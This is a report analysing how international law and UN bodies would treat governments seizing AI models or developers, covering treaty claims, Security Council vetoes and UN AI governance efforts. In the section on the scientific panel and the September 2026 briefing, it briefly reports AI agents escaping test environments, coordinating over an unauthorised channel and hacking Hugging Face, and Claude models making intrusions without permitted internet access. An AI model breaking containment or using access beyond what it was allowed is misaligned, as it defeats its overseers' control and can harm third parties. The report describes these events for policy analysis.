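The judges held that a temporary requisition open to appeal was not a taking unless it significantly deprived the owners of their interest. They doubted that it had, because ELSI was heading for bankruptcy anyway and nobody could show that the planned sale would have worked. They also rejected the claim that the mayor had acted arbitrarily. An order that is illegal under national law is arbitrary under international law only if it "shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety". Judge Stephen Schwebel argued in dissent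 that Raytheon had ample resources and stood ready to finance the sale, so the requisition had deprived it of a real opportunity.

Unlike ELSI, a frontier developer may be solvent when the government seizes its models, which would strengthen its case. The judges said that ELSI's requisition might have been a taking if the government had extended it, and delayed the appeal, while the company was still solvent. AI models also age so quickly that a developer could lose its place at the frontier after six months without control of them. But this makes the remedy worse too, because a judgment two decades later would concern a model that nobody had used for most of that time.

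### Whose government may complain

The United States could sue over ELSI, an Italian company, because it had a treaty with Italy. Without a treaty, shareholders are in a much weaker position. The Court set out the general rule in 1970, in the *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited*. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company whose subsidiaries had supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish business passed to a new local company. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of shareholders it said were Belgian, and lost by fifteen votes to one. The Court held that any wrong had been done to the company, so only the company's own state, Canada, could claim for it. Canada had stopped pressing the matter in 1955. The judges feared that letting every shareholder's state sue would produce competing claims.

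This rule is a problem for foreign investors in American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the US government nationalised one of them, the state entitled to protect the company would be the one that had taken it. Some lawyers have argued for an exception in such cases, but the Court declined to recognise a general one in 2007, in a dispute between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Foreign shareholders would normally need a treaty that protects them directly.

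Their government would also need a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to submit a particular case, by signing a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by each making a general declaration that accepts its jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has such a declaration in force. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. Britain's case against Iran over oil ended in 1952 because Iran had not consented to the Court hearing it. Even a state that wins depends on the Security Council if the loser refuses to comply.

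### A Japanese investor in an American laboratory

An older treaty, the *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation* that the United States and Japan signed in April 1953, gives both protection and access to the Court. It might apply if Congress nationalised an American laboratory in which a Japanese company held 10 per cent of the shares. Japan's SoftBank, for example, has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI.

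Article VI(3) allows a state to take property only for a public purpose and with prompt payment of just compensation. The payment must be the "full equivalent" of what the state took, in a form the owner can actually use, and the government must arrange for it by the time it takes the property. If the laboratory was worth $500 billion, the investor could claim about $50 billion. The two sides would dispute the figure, above all whether to value the shares before or after rumours of nationalisation had driven down the price.

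The second paragraph of the treaty's Protocol avoids the *Barcelona Traction* problem by extending the duty to compensate to interests held "directly or indirectly" in the property, so the duty applies even though the company itself is American. Article VI(4) also prohibits discrimination against firms in which Japanese investors have a substantial interest, and it covers "public control" as well as public ownership. Japan could invoke this rule if Washington took control of this laboratory but not of comparable American-owned ones.

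The US government would then turn to the exceptions in Article XXI. One permits a state to take measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". The United States relied on a matching clause against Iran, and the International Court of Justice held that it had to prove that its measures were necessary. Governments have some discretion, but the Court would not simply accept their assertions. Another exception covers the production of arms and the supply of military establishments. In Iran's case, the Court read the equivalent clause narrowly, as concerning a state's regulation of its own arms production and trade, or of arms trade with the other party. Seizing a laboratory that supplies the American armed forces would come much closer to that than freezing Iranian assets did, but seizing a chatbot for the general public would not.

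Japan's best answer is that security might require the government to control the laboratory but could hardly require it to leave the investor unpaid. The United States could reply that the treaty does not "preclude" a security measure, so neither the duty to pay nor the treaty's other duties would apply. The text does not settle this point, and tens of billions of dollars could depend on it.

Article XXIV(2) sends disputes that diplomacy has not resolved to the International Court of Justice. Only Japan could bring the case, and it might well prefer to negotiate because it relies on the United States for its defence. The investor would probably have to go through the American courts first. The Court waived that requirement in the Iranian case because the companies had no reasonable prospect of success, since American judges apply a recent statute even when it conflicts with an older treaty.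 But the Japanese investor could rely on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation, which Congress cannot override by statute.

If Japan won, the United States would probably have to pay compensation. The treaty allows a government to take property if it pays for it, so payment would cure the breach and the United States could keep the laboratory. Iran filed its case in June 2016 and obtained its judgment in March 2023, but the amount of compensation still had to be settled. By then the United States had ended its treaty with Iran on a year's notice. The Court held that the United States still owed compensation for earlier breaches, but that it could no longer order the United States to stop because the obligation had lapsed. Article XXV(3) of the Japanese treaty also allows termination on one year's notice.

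### Taking a system from another country

The law is much stricter once soldiers cross a border, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids even the threat of force against another state. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lists the exceptions: the territorial state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or the state using force is defending itself against an armed attack. Many lawyers extend self-defence to imminent attacks. A government might therefore have a legal argument for raiding a foreign data centre to stop an attack already under way, but not for raiding one because it feared falling behind or merely suspected that a rival's model could become dangerous.

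Stealing the weights over a network would probably fall below this threshold. According to Terranova, most states agree that a cyber operation would justify self-defence if it caused significant damage to property, serious injury or deaths. Copying a file causes none of these, so the victim could not lawfully bomb the thief's servers in reply, however valuable the model.

The ban on intervention in another state's affairs does not fit well either. The Court held in Nicaragua's case in 1986 that unlawful intervention involves coercion over choices a state is entitled to make freely. Secretly copying a model does not force anyone to make a choice. A government would have a much weaker legal defense if it stole a model and threatened to publish it unless the other state lifted its export controls.

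Governments disagree about whether the intrusion itself violates sovereignty. Britain argued in 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against entering another state's computer systems without permission. France said in 2019 that a cyber operation against French systems may breach its sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of the law on cyber operations, concludes that peacetime spying is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be. China and the United States promised each other in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but that was a political commitment, and a government that wanted the weights for its armed forces could say that it did not apply.

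The disagreement affects how the victim may respond. If the theft broke international law, the victim could take countermeasures, which are non-violent steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation. If it didn't, the victim could take only steps that are already lawful, such as expelling diplomats or prosecuting the hackers if it caught them.

### Users and staff

Human rights law gives weak protection to people whom the property rules don't cover. The main global treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, contains no right to property, but it does protect the right to seek and receive information through any medium. A user who lost access to a model could try to rely on that right, though a government may restrict it by law where national security makes this necessary. The United States has also long maintained that it owes the Covenant's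 duties only to people on its own territory, which would have made it hard for the millions of foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 to rely on the Covenant.

Privacy may give users a stronger claim. A state that took over a running service could acquire the private conversations stored on it, and the Covenant forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. But this is an objection to reading the conversations, and it would not require the state to return the company.

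The staff could rely on the Covenant's ban on forced labour. A government that ordered researchers to keep working after they had resigned would appear to breach it, unless the order fell under the exceptions for military service or for emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community. The June licensing order also raised a question of equal treatment, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its best models whatever their individual records. But neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain to the UN committee that monitors the Covenant, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Europe offers more legal recourse, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as people, so a British or French nationalisation could end up before the court in Strasbourg.

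### Which seizures are unlawful

| Form of seizure | Position in international law | Who could bring a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting access by law | Usually lawful without payment | Rarely anyone, unless a treaty forbids the particular restriction |
| Requisition or compelled access | Usually lawful; compensation is due if it significantly deprives a protected foreign owner | The foreign owner or its home state, if a treaty allows |
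| Controlling share | Lawful if bought by agreement; if forced, treated much like nationalisation | As for requisition |
| Nationalisation | Lawful for a public purpose, without discrimination and with compensation to foreign owners | As for requisition |
| Armed seizure abroad | Unlawful without consent, Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence | The state attacked |
| Theft of weights by cyber operation | Unsettled; probably not a use of force | The state whose systems were entered, if it can identify the thief |

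Even a restriction on access can break a treaty if it favours some countries over others. Article XIV of the US–Japan treaty generally forbids either state to ban exports of a product to the other unless it restricts exports to all third countries in the same way. The June order would have met that test because it covered every foreigner. A "trusted partner" scheme that admitted Canada and left out Japan might not. But Japan would first have to show that access to an AI model is a product, and the United States could still invoke the security exception.

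## What could the Security Council order, and who could block it?

The Security Council has the legal power to order a government to release an AI system it has seized, and to enforce the order with sanctions or armed force. It must first find that the seizure threatens international peace, a judgement the Charter leaves to the Council's members. Winning the vote would be harder, because any of the five permanent members can veto the order, and nearly all the leading AI developers have their headquarters in those five countries.

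### Bringing a seizure to the Council

Under Article 35 of the United Nations Charter, any member state may bring a dispute or a dangerous situation to the Council. The Secretary-General may do so under Article 99. A company has no such right, so a developer whose models had been seized would need a government, normally its own, to bring the matter to the Council.

Getting the Council to meet is fairly easy. Nicaragua's ambassador used one sentence to request an emergency session on its dispute with the United States (Astorga, 1986, *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*), and the Council met four days later. A permanent member cannot veto the agenda, because a decision to discuss a matter is procedural and needs only nine of the fifteen votes. In January 2022 Russia tried to prevent a public meeting about the troops it had massed around Ukraine, and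 lost by ten votes to two. States outside the Council can also take part, without a vote, if the matter especially affects them.

At this stage the Council usually works under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. It can investigate, urge the parties to negotiate or go to court, and recommend terms. A government that has seized an AI system may ignore this advice.

### Is a seizure a threat to the peace?

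The Security Council orders binding measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Before it can adopt enforcement measures, the Council must find, under Article 39, that peace is under threat or already broken, or that a state has committed aggression, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*.

The Charter does not define a threat to peace. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the independent research group Security Council Report, describes the Council's decision that a threat exists as political rather than strictly legal. In 2014, for example, the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no army was involved. In 2020 it said only that the coronavirus pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, which is the weaker language of Chapter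 VI.

South Africa is a closer precedent for AI. In Resolution 418 of 1977, the Council found that the apartheid government's acquisition of arms, in view of its policies and acts, threatened the peace, and imposed a mandatory arms embargo. The Council was judging what that government might do with the weapons, since buying them was not unlawful in itself. It could reason the same way if a government with a record of attacking its neighbours seized a model able to break into their power grids. It would struggle to find a threat to the peace if a peaceful government nationalised a laboratory, and a seizure that only cost foreign investors money would hardly qualify.

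The Council has no test for making these distinctions, so its fifteen members would have no agreed way to tell whether a seized model was dangerous or merely valuable. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists five gaps in how the Council deals with AI. Two of them are that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped" and that the Council has no structured access to technical experts.

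The Center recommends using the Council's existing tools to clarify how AI relates to Article 39, because the permanent members do not agree on creating a new body. They may not want the clarification either, because if they help define when control of an AI model threatens the peace, others could apply that definition to their laboratories. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) found members divided over the Council's role in AI threats. Only four of the fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI that December, according to the Stimson Center, a US think tank.

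The Security Council would still have the legal power to act. If nine members voted to call a seizure a threat to the peace and no permanent member vetoed the decision, no court could easily overrule them.

### From a standstill order to armed force

Once the Council is acting under Chapter VII, it can begin with provisional measures under Article 40, which are meant to stop a situation getting worse and do not prejudge anyone's rights. These might be its most useful power over AI, because a government can copy a model's weights within hours. The Council could tell the government to seal a data centre and not to run or copy the model while talks continue. Lawyers disagree about whether a measure is binding if the Council only "calls upon" a state to take it, so the Council would do better to say explicitly that it has decided on the measure.

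Article 41 covers sanctions. Its non-exhaustive list of measures includes cutting economic relations and "other means of communication". According to Security Council Report, some lawyers read that phrase as including digital networks. The Council could order states to stop selling chips to the government concerned, freeze the seized company's foreign assets, or block traffic to its service. A chip embargo would probably hurt most. It would depend on Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Taiwan is not a UN member but has generally followed UN sanctions voluntarily.

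If the Council considers that sanctions would be inadequate, it can authorise force under Article 42 without trying them first. The founders expected states to commit troops to the Council through special agreements, but no state ever concluded one, so the Council has to rely on willing governments. Article 42 mentions only air, sea and land forces, but some lawyers argue that its purpose also covers cyber operations, which in this case might mean erasing stolen weights from a government's servers. That would be more proportionate than bombing the building that houses them, but neither would destroy copies stored elsewhere.

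Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 places that duty above their obligations under any other treaty. A state ordered to freeze a nationalised laboratory's assets could not cite an investment treaty as grounds for refusing. In 1992, Libya argued that an aviation treaty entitled it to try two men accused of the Lockerbie bombing in its own courts. The International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya from a Council resolution requiring the men's surrender, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty.

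Regional courts have sometimes been less deferential. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the European measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's sanctions list, because he had not been given a proper chance to defend himself. An AI company on such a list could try the same argument in Europe.

### Nine votes and no veto

Article 27 requires nine votes in favour for any substantive decision, with no permanent member voting against. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Resolution 2817 passed with Russia abstaining. Russia's delegate recalled his country's dislike of the text and its abstention in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). A draft can also fail for lack of support. A Russian text on the same war won only four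 votes, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, so it would have failed even without the US vote against it.

In most seizures that would matter, the host state could veto any order against itself, because few leading AI developers are based outside the permanent members of the Security Council. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese. France has Mistral, and Britain has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, although its parent company is American. Russia is the only permanent member without a developer of similar standing.

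Permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by the end of 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. Britain and France have not cast one since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution that criticized the US invasion of Panama. The count leaves out what diplomats call the pocket veto, when sponsors weaken a draft or never put it to a vote because a permanent member has threatened to block it.

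The veto has a serious justification. The powers that sponsored the Charter said in 1945 that they could not be expected to accept a duty to act on a decision they had opposed. Without the veto, nine votes could commit the UN to confronting a nuclear-armed state over its AI programme. Abolishing it would require an amendment under Article 108, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

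As one narrow exception, a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI and from those encouraging settlement through regional bodies. States observed the rule in eight recorded cases between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, and compliance since 1960 has been extremely rare. The legal scholar Akira Kato argues that the rule still binds states. Even if they obeyed it, it would achieve little here. The United States might have to abstain when the Council urged it to negotiate over a model it had cut off, but it could still vote against an order to restore the service.

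### Rules for every state

The Council can also make rules that are not tied to one crisis. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and forbid people on its territory to fund them. It adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, shortly after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan was found to have sold nuclear technology through a network that included private firms. That resolution requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology needed to make them.

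Neither resolution gives orders to companies directly. Banks screen their customers and exporters apply for licences because governments passed or tightened national laws. The Council could reach AI developers in the same way, for example by requiring every state to make them protect their model weights from theft. Resolution 1540 may already cover some models. Its definition of controlled items includes technology that is on national control lists and could help to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a model that gave serious help with biological weapons might qualify if a government listed it.

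But these resolutions would be poor models for preventing seizure. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one that does not act under a state's lawful authority, which leaves out a government laboratory. A duty to secure model weights would also give governments a reason to license developers, supervise them closely or take them over. An AI version of Resolution 1540 could therefore make seizure by governments more likely, even as it made theft by criminals harder.

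A rule against seizure itself would require the permanent members to restrict their own conduct, whereas in 2001 and 2004 they mainly restricted terrorists and smugglers. Some other states complained in 2004 that fifteen governments were legislating for the whole world, and they would have more reason to complain about AI rules written by the countries that own most of the technology.

### A permanent member takes over its own laboratory

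Suppose Congress nationalises OpenAI and the new managers cut off foreign customers. Brazil writes to the Security Council, and nine members agree to hold a meeting. There, the American ambassador calls the takeover a domestic matter.

Brazil's supporters could then propose a resolution under Chapter VI asking the United States to negotiate over access. The United States should arguably abstain, but it could vote against the resolution on the grounds that this is only a "situation" and not a "dispute", a distinction the Charter makes without explaining it. Brazil's supporters could instead propose that the Council declare a threat to the peace and order the United States to restore the service, but the United States could properly veto that order.

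The United States probably would not need to use its veto. China has little interest in a rule against governments taking control of AI companies, and Britain and France might want to keep the freedom to do so themselves. The sponsors would see that they lacked the votes and withdraw the draft. If China took over DeepSeek instead, the likely outcome would also be an angry meeting and no resolution.

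### A state without a veto seizes a foreign data centre

Suppose a government in the Gulf or South-East Asia occupies a data centre in its country that belongs to an American company, and the weights of a frontier model are still on the machines. That government has no veto, and the United States is allowed to vote for Chapter VII measures even though it is a party to the dispute. The Council could order the government to seal the building, and could impose a chip embargo if it refused.

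The United States would still need eight other votes and no veto from China or Russia. It would have to show that the seizure endangered other states, since otherwise the matter would be a claim for compensation. That argument would be strongest if the model could be used for serious cyberattacks, because China and Russia might then fear becoming targets. It would be much weaker if the seizing government had quietly offered one of them a copy.

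A Security Council resolution may fail despite broad support, as a vote in April 2026 shows. Bahrain and its neighbours wanted the Council to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed to shipping. Bahrain spent nearly three weeks on six versions of the text, according to the United Nations transcript, and the sponsors removed the references to Chapter VII and to "all necessary measures". UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reported that eleven members voted for the draft and that China and Russia vetoed it. A government with three weeks' warning of a vote could copy an AI model as many times as it liked.

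The United States would therefore probably act first, by stopping chip deliveries and imposing its own sanctions, while the company tried to lock or erase its machines remotely. The Council might then pass a resolution obliging other states to join in. This is the only one of the three cases in which a binding order is realistic, and only if no permanent member protects the government responsible.

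### One permanent member steals another's weights

In the third case, American officials conclude that Chinese intelligence has copied the weights of an American model and complain to the Council. China denies it. The United States would have to decide how much evidence to reveal, because publishing it could expose its own spying. Even a reliable trace to a particular computer might not show who gave the order. Security Council Report notes that many states want strong evidence before they publicly blame another government for a cyber operation.

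The Council could investigate under Article 34. Because that article is in Chapter VI, both governments should abstain from the vote. Nine of the other thirteen members would then have to vote in favor, and Russia could still veto the inquiry. China could veto an order under Chapter VII.

In March 2020, Britain, Estonia and the United States used a closed Council meeting to accuse Russian military intelligence of a cyberattack on Georgia, and the Council took no action. This is a modest precedent for what would probably happen if one permanent member stole an AI system from another. The victim would likely accuse the thief at the Council and respond with its own sanctions, criminal charges or a theft in return.

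### Ways round a veto

When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter. Under Uniting for Peace, a procedure the Assembly created in 1950 during the Korean War, it can call an emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral. According to Security Council Report, the Council has done so eight times, including over Suez in 1956 and most recently over Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly can also start the procedure itself by a majority vote, and had done so five times by the end of 2025.

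The Assembly now meets throughout the year and often discusses matters that are before the Council, so it no longer really needs the special procedure. It could advise states to stop selling chips to a government that had seized a model, but each state would decide for itself whether to comply. Such a recommendation would also need the support of two-thirds of the members voting. The Assembly has often defended nationalisation, so it might not condemn a government for taking over a company in its own country.

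Since April 2022, a standing rule has also required the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The permanent member that cast the veto does not have to explain it, but through 2025 every one of them chose to. In the debate after the Hormuz veto, Russia and China publicly defended their votes but did not change them. Russia said that the draft would have given a "carte blanche" for further aggression against Iran, and China said that the Council must not license the use of force. Kuwait replied on behalf of the Gulf states and promised a new draft.

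The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the state concerned. An opinion could be useful where the law is unsettled, as it is on whether copying weights over a network violates sovereignty, but it takes time and is not binding. The Assembly asked about Britain's control of the Chagos Islands in June 2017, and the judges advised in February 2019 that Britain should leave as rapidly as possible. A frontier model would have long since become obsolete in that time. Britain rejected the advice, then signed a treaty in 2025 to hand sovereignty to Mauritius.

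### *Nicaragua v. United States*

A binding court judgment does not get round the veto either. In the 1980s the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government and was involved in mining the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. After the Court decided it could hear the case, the United States refused to take any further part. On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* that the United States had unlawfully used force, intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and violated its sovereignty. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparations.

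Nicaragua turned to the Security Council, as Article 94 allows. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* records that the United States vetoed two drafts, on 31 July and 28 October. Each received eleven votes in favour, one against and three abstentions. The October draft is the UN Security Council's *Congo, Ghana, Madagascar, Trinidad and Tobago and United Arab Emirates* (1986), named after its sponsors. It called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to report back, but it threatened no sanctions.

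The American delegate argued that the United States had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction and that the Charter could not create that consent. According to the Security Council's record of the debate, he also said that President Reagan had just signed a law authorising more aid to the rebels. The duty to abstain did not clearly apply, because Nicaragua had relied on Article 94, which is outside Chapter VI.

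A week after the October veto, the Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, again without effect. The Court never fixed the amount of reparations. *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (2017) recounts that a new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in September 1991, citing agreements with the United States on economic, commercial and technical development. A state that won a judgment against the United States over a seized AI system could expect the same veto and might have similar reasons to settle.

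### The price of condemnation

Defenders of the UN can reply that losing such votes still harms a government, and that governments work hard to avoid it. Their best example is South Africa. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, yet they let the arms embargo through in 1977, after years of condemnation had made their position harder to defend. Assembly votes can also lead to practical steps. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up.

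For a government that seized an AI system, the cost would come largely from lost customers and suppliers. The June 2026 shutdown led foreign governments to look for alternatives to American models without any UN vote. A condemnation backed by 140 states could help them coordinate by giving them a common reason to stop buying the seized service or to refuse its owner sites for new data centres. That would put a lot of money at risk for a government that had taken over a developer for its worldwide revenue.

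Isolation would matter less to a government that wanted the model for its armed forces or spies and had enough chips at home to run it. The United States kept supporting the Nicaraguan rebels after the judgment because it thought the stakes justified accepting the criticism. Congress cut off their military aid in 1988, but probably more because of the Iran-Contra scandal and a regional peace plan than because of the Court.

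## What have international bodies built for AI, and does it bind governments?

The United Nations has created a panel of scientists to study AI and a yearly meeting at which governments discuss it. Neither can order a government to do anything, and both are restricted to non-military matters. The Security Council could give orders, but it appears not to have adopted any resolution on AI, though it has held meetings on the subject since 2023. Talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold further talks. Supporters of these bodies argue that governments need shared evidence before they can agree on rules.

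### The General Assembly's resolutions

The General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI in 2024. In March the United States sponsored one on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July China sponsored one on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote and cover only civilian uses. The third, in December, covered military AI and affirmed that existing international law applies to it.

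All three resolutions are recommendations. The March resolution comes closest to addressing seizure, because it calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. That request would cover a government that seized a model to watch its own population, but not one that seized a model to process taxes faster. The resolutions address how states use AI and who benefits from it, but not who should own it.

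In September 2024, world leaders also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. That December, Guterres told the Security Council that it was the first AI governance framework with universal endorsement, according to the United Nations transcript. The compact committed governments to set up the scientific panel and the yearly meeting, and asked for ways to pay for AI in developing countries. Guterres presented options in August 2025, but they were all voluntary. Money for its own data centres would help a country that fears losing access to a foreign model more than a declaration would, but voluntary contributions are unlikely to buy much compute at the prices the leading developers pay.

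### The scientific panel

The Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, again without a vote. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and its main task is to write a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing any. The Assembly did vote on the panel's members in February 2026, and appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel started work despite the American objection.

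The panel has worked quickly by UN standards. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report before governments met in Geneva in July 2026, according to a UN transcript. In September the panel published an account of a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites that account as background to the Security Council's September meeting on AI.

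But the panel cannot enter a laboratory, demand documents or insist on testing a model. It relies on what companies publish or choose to share. A seizure could make its work harder, because a government laboratory can classify serious accidents that a private developer's customers and investors would expect to hear about.

The panel's mandate covers only non-military matters, which adds to the difficulty. If a government nationalised a developer and placed it under the defence ministry, the panel could still write about the civilian versions of the developer's models, but the ministry could refuse any question about the rest as outside the mandate. A hospital and an air force can use the same weights, so the government would have a lot of freedom to decide which questions were military.

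### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every country may take part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chairs write a summary instead of a negotiated text, so no government has to accept anything in it.

The dialogue's first meeting opened six days after the US Commerce Department withdrew its licence requirement for Anthropic's models. The timing gave any government that had lost access a good opportunity to complain in front of the other participants. But the dialogue had no power to rule on a complaint, and a government that lost access in August would have to wait until the following year to raise the matter there.

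Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that states should use both bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and ways to evaluate and verify risks. He also said they should work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, Xinhua reported. He wants the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He will have left office long before that deadline.

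By the UN's count, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. In his 2026 speech, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that the United States would have no part in, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

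### The Security Council's meetings on AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to a Reuters report reposted as *UN Security Council Meets For The First Time* (2023). Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to monitor AI and administer agreed rules.

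The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024. One outside speaker, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted governments to support free, open models trained jointly in data centres around the world. This would be a strong defence against seizure, though he did not present it as one, because no government could take away a model that everybody already had. Nobody could withdraw a dangerous model either. LeCun saw little reason to worry about that, since he thought current AI posed no significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. The other outside speaker, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, proposed an international network of AI research institutes.

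South Korea's president chaired the third meeting, on 24 September 2025. Bengio told the Council that AI could tip the balance of power towards a few companies or countries, and that governments needed rules to prevent its abuse "to gain an unfair advantage over other nations", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also called for better technology to verify agreements, because states may not trust each other. These remarks were closer to the problem of seizure than anything the Council had heard before. But he also said that governments must have "substantial visibility and control" over advances in AI. He was arguing against letting companies make decisions behind closed doors, but a government could quote the same words to justify nationalising an AI company.

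Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, asked for smaller models that need less data and for shared public computing. If these worked well enough, they would reduce the harm a seizure could do to countries without a frontier developer.

The Council's members also discussed AI informally, including at meetings on disinformation in December 2023 and trustworthy AI in April 2025, according to Security Council Report. On 2 September 2026 they held another informal discussion, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as focused on practical matters.

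### The briefing of 23 September 2026

The Council's next major meeting was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot says he called the meeting because of the attack on Hugging Face and a series of intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models, which were not supposed to have internet access. France also argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace because it makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

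The speakers mostly asked for ways to find out what AI systems were doing. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their proposals:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new threats.
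- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to verify each other's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done, and wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries would not hold all the power.

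None of them is reported to have asked for a rule against governments taking control of AI companies, even though the United States had blacklisted Anthropic that year and restricted its models. Bengio named the concentration of power as one of three major threats, though. Altman, if anything, invited more government involvement. He said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

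The permanent members disagreed about what to do next. Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for safety rules and more transparency from companies. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that China's ambassador spoke of giving equal weight to development and security. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned against a "drift toward global governance", and Russia wanted each state to set its own controls. With two permanent members taking those positions, a binding resolution had little chance. Barrot nevertheless calls the meeting the first step in a long but irreversible effort to regulate AI.

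An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could begin to fill the Council's gap in technical advice, but it can only advise, and the governments that hold the leading models can still choose to share little with it. At the open debate six days later, Guterres presented his proposed framework and reminded the members that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

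### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by 2026. The conference that ended on 21 November instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

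*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker. Løvold's organisation campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and its outline matches the press reports. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and overnight it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. In the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and reportedly to the prohibitions too, and by half past three both were gone.

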